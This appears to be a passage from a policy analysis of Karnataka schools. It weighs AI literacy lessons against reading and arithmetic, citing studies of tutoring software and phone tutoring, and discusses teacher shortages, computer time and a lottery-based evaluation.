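The tutor that the state is developing with IIT Dharwad doesn't start until Class 8, so a child who can't divide at eleven would wait two years for it. It has no public results yet. The case for starting such a tutor earlier is fairly strong, because a pupil who can't divide by Class 8 already can't follow much of the mathematics syllabus.

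American research suggests that good tutoring software can help. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) combines 18 studies and finds an average gain of 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. Low-achieving pupils gained about as much as others, which is encouraging for Karnataka. But the effects were smaller in studies that included rural schools, and most of Karnataka's small government schools are rural.

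An Indian trial had better results. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) followed 619 pupils in Delhi who entered a lottery for free places at after-school centres, where software adjusted to each child's level. After four and a half months, the winners had gained 0.37 standard deviations more than the others in mathematics and 0.23 more in Hindi. The centres also provided extra hours and small-group teaching by an assistant, so the software may account for only part of the gains. Kalika Deepa might achieve less if schools fit it into the ordinary school day without small-group teaching.

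Karnataka is also piloting a way to teach arithmetic without AI, in which a person tutors the child by phone. J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, reports that researchers found promising results in Botswana before trying the method in India and four other countries. The tutoring needs only a family phone, so it could reach children whose schools have no computer.

### Whether the two aims compete

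How much time AI takes from basic skills depends on the length of the course. India's Right to Education Act sets a minimum of 1,000 teaching hours a year for Classes 6 to 8. The 20 hours of AI lessons in the CBSE's Class 6 course would take 2 per cent of that, which is unlikely to do much damage to reading. The full 100-hour course would take a tenth, and a course as long as the CBSE's in Class 9 would take a fifth. Either would be hard to defend when so many children cannot read a simple text.

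The competition for teachers is more serious, especially since about a quarter of primary posts are vacant. In a small school, the same person may have to run Kalika Deepa, help the slowest readers and learn to teach AI. Teachers are also called away for other duties. In August 2026, many were revising the voter rolls as election officers, according to The New Indian Express' *To SIR, Without Love* (2026). The state can afford five days of AI training for one teacher per school, but it should hold the training in the holidays and pay teachers for their time.

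Some of that training would serve both aims. In the September survey of 797 teachers in Karnataka and three other states, 26 per cent used AI regularly, mostly to explain difficult ideas and prepare activities and worksheets. More than half of those who used AI tools had entered a pupil's name, marks or photograph, The New Indian Express reported. A teacher who learns not to enter these details can use AI more safely to prepare a reading exercise, and can explain to Class 6 pupils why privacy matters.

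Whether a school has enough computer time for both basic skills and AI depends on how many computers it has. Kalika Deepa schools average about 126 pupils. If every pupil used the software for an hour a week without sharing a computer, a school with six computers would need them for 21 of its roughly 29 teaching hours, leaving enough time for AI lessons. A school with three computers would need them for 42 hours, more than the school week, so it should keep them for reading and arithmetic, where the evidence of benefit is better, and teach AI on paper.

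AI lessons can also give children some practice in basic skills, as the dice exercise does with reading and counting. Nobody has shown that this practice improves reading or arithmetic, and it does not replace proper help, but such exercises are better for a struggling reader than a list of definitions.

Karnataka could test whether the AI lessons harm children's reading. In September 2026, the newspaper Udayavani reported that monthly assessments of children's literacy had become compulsory. If these cover Class 6, the education department could choose a few hundred schools, start the lessons in half of them by lottery, and compare the two groups' reading scores at the end of the year.
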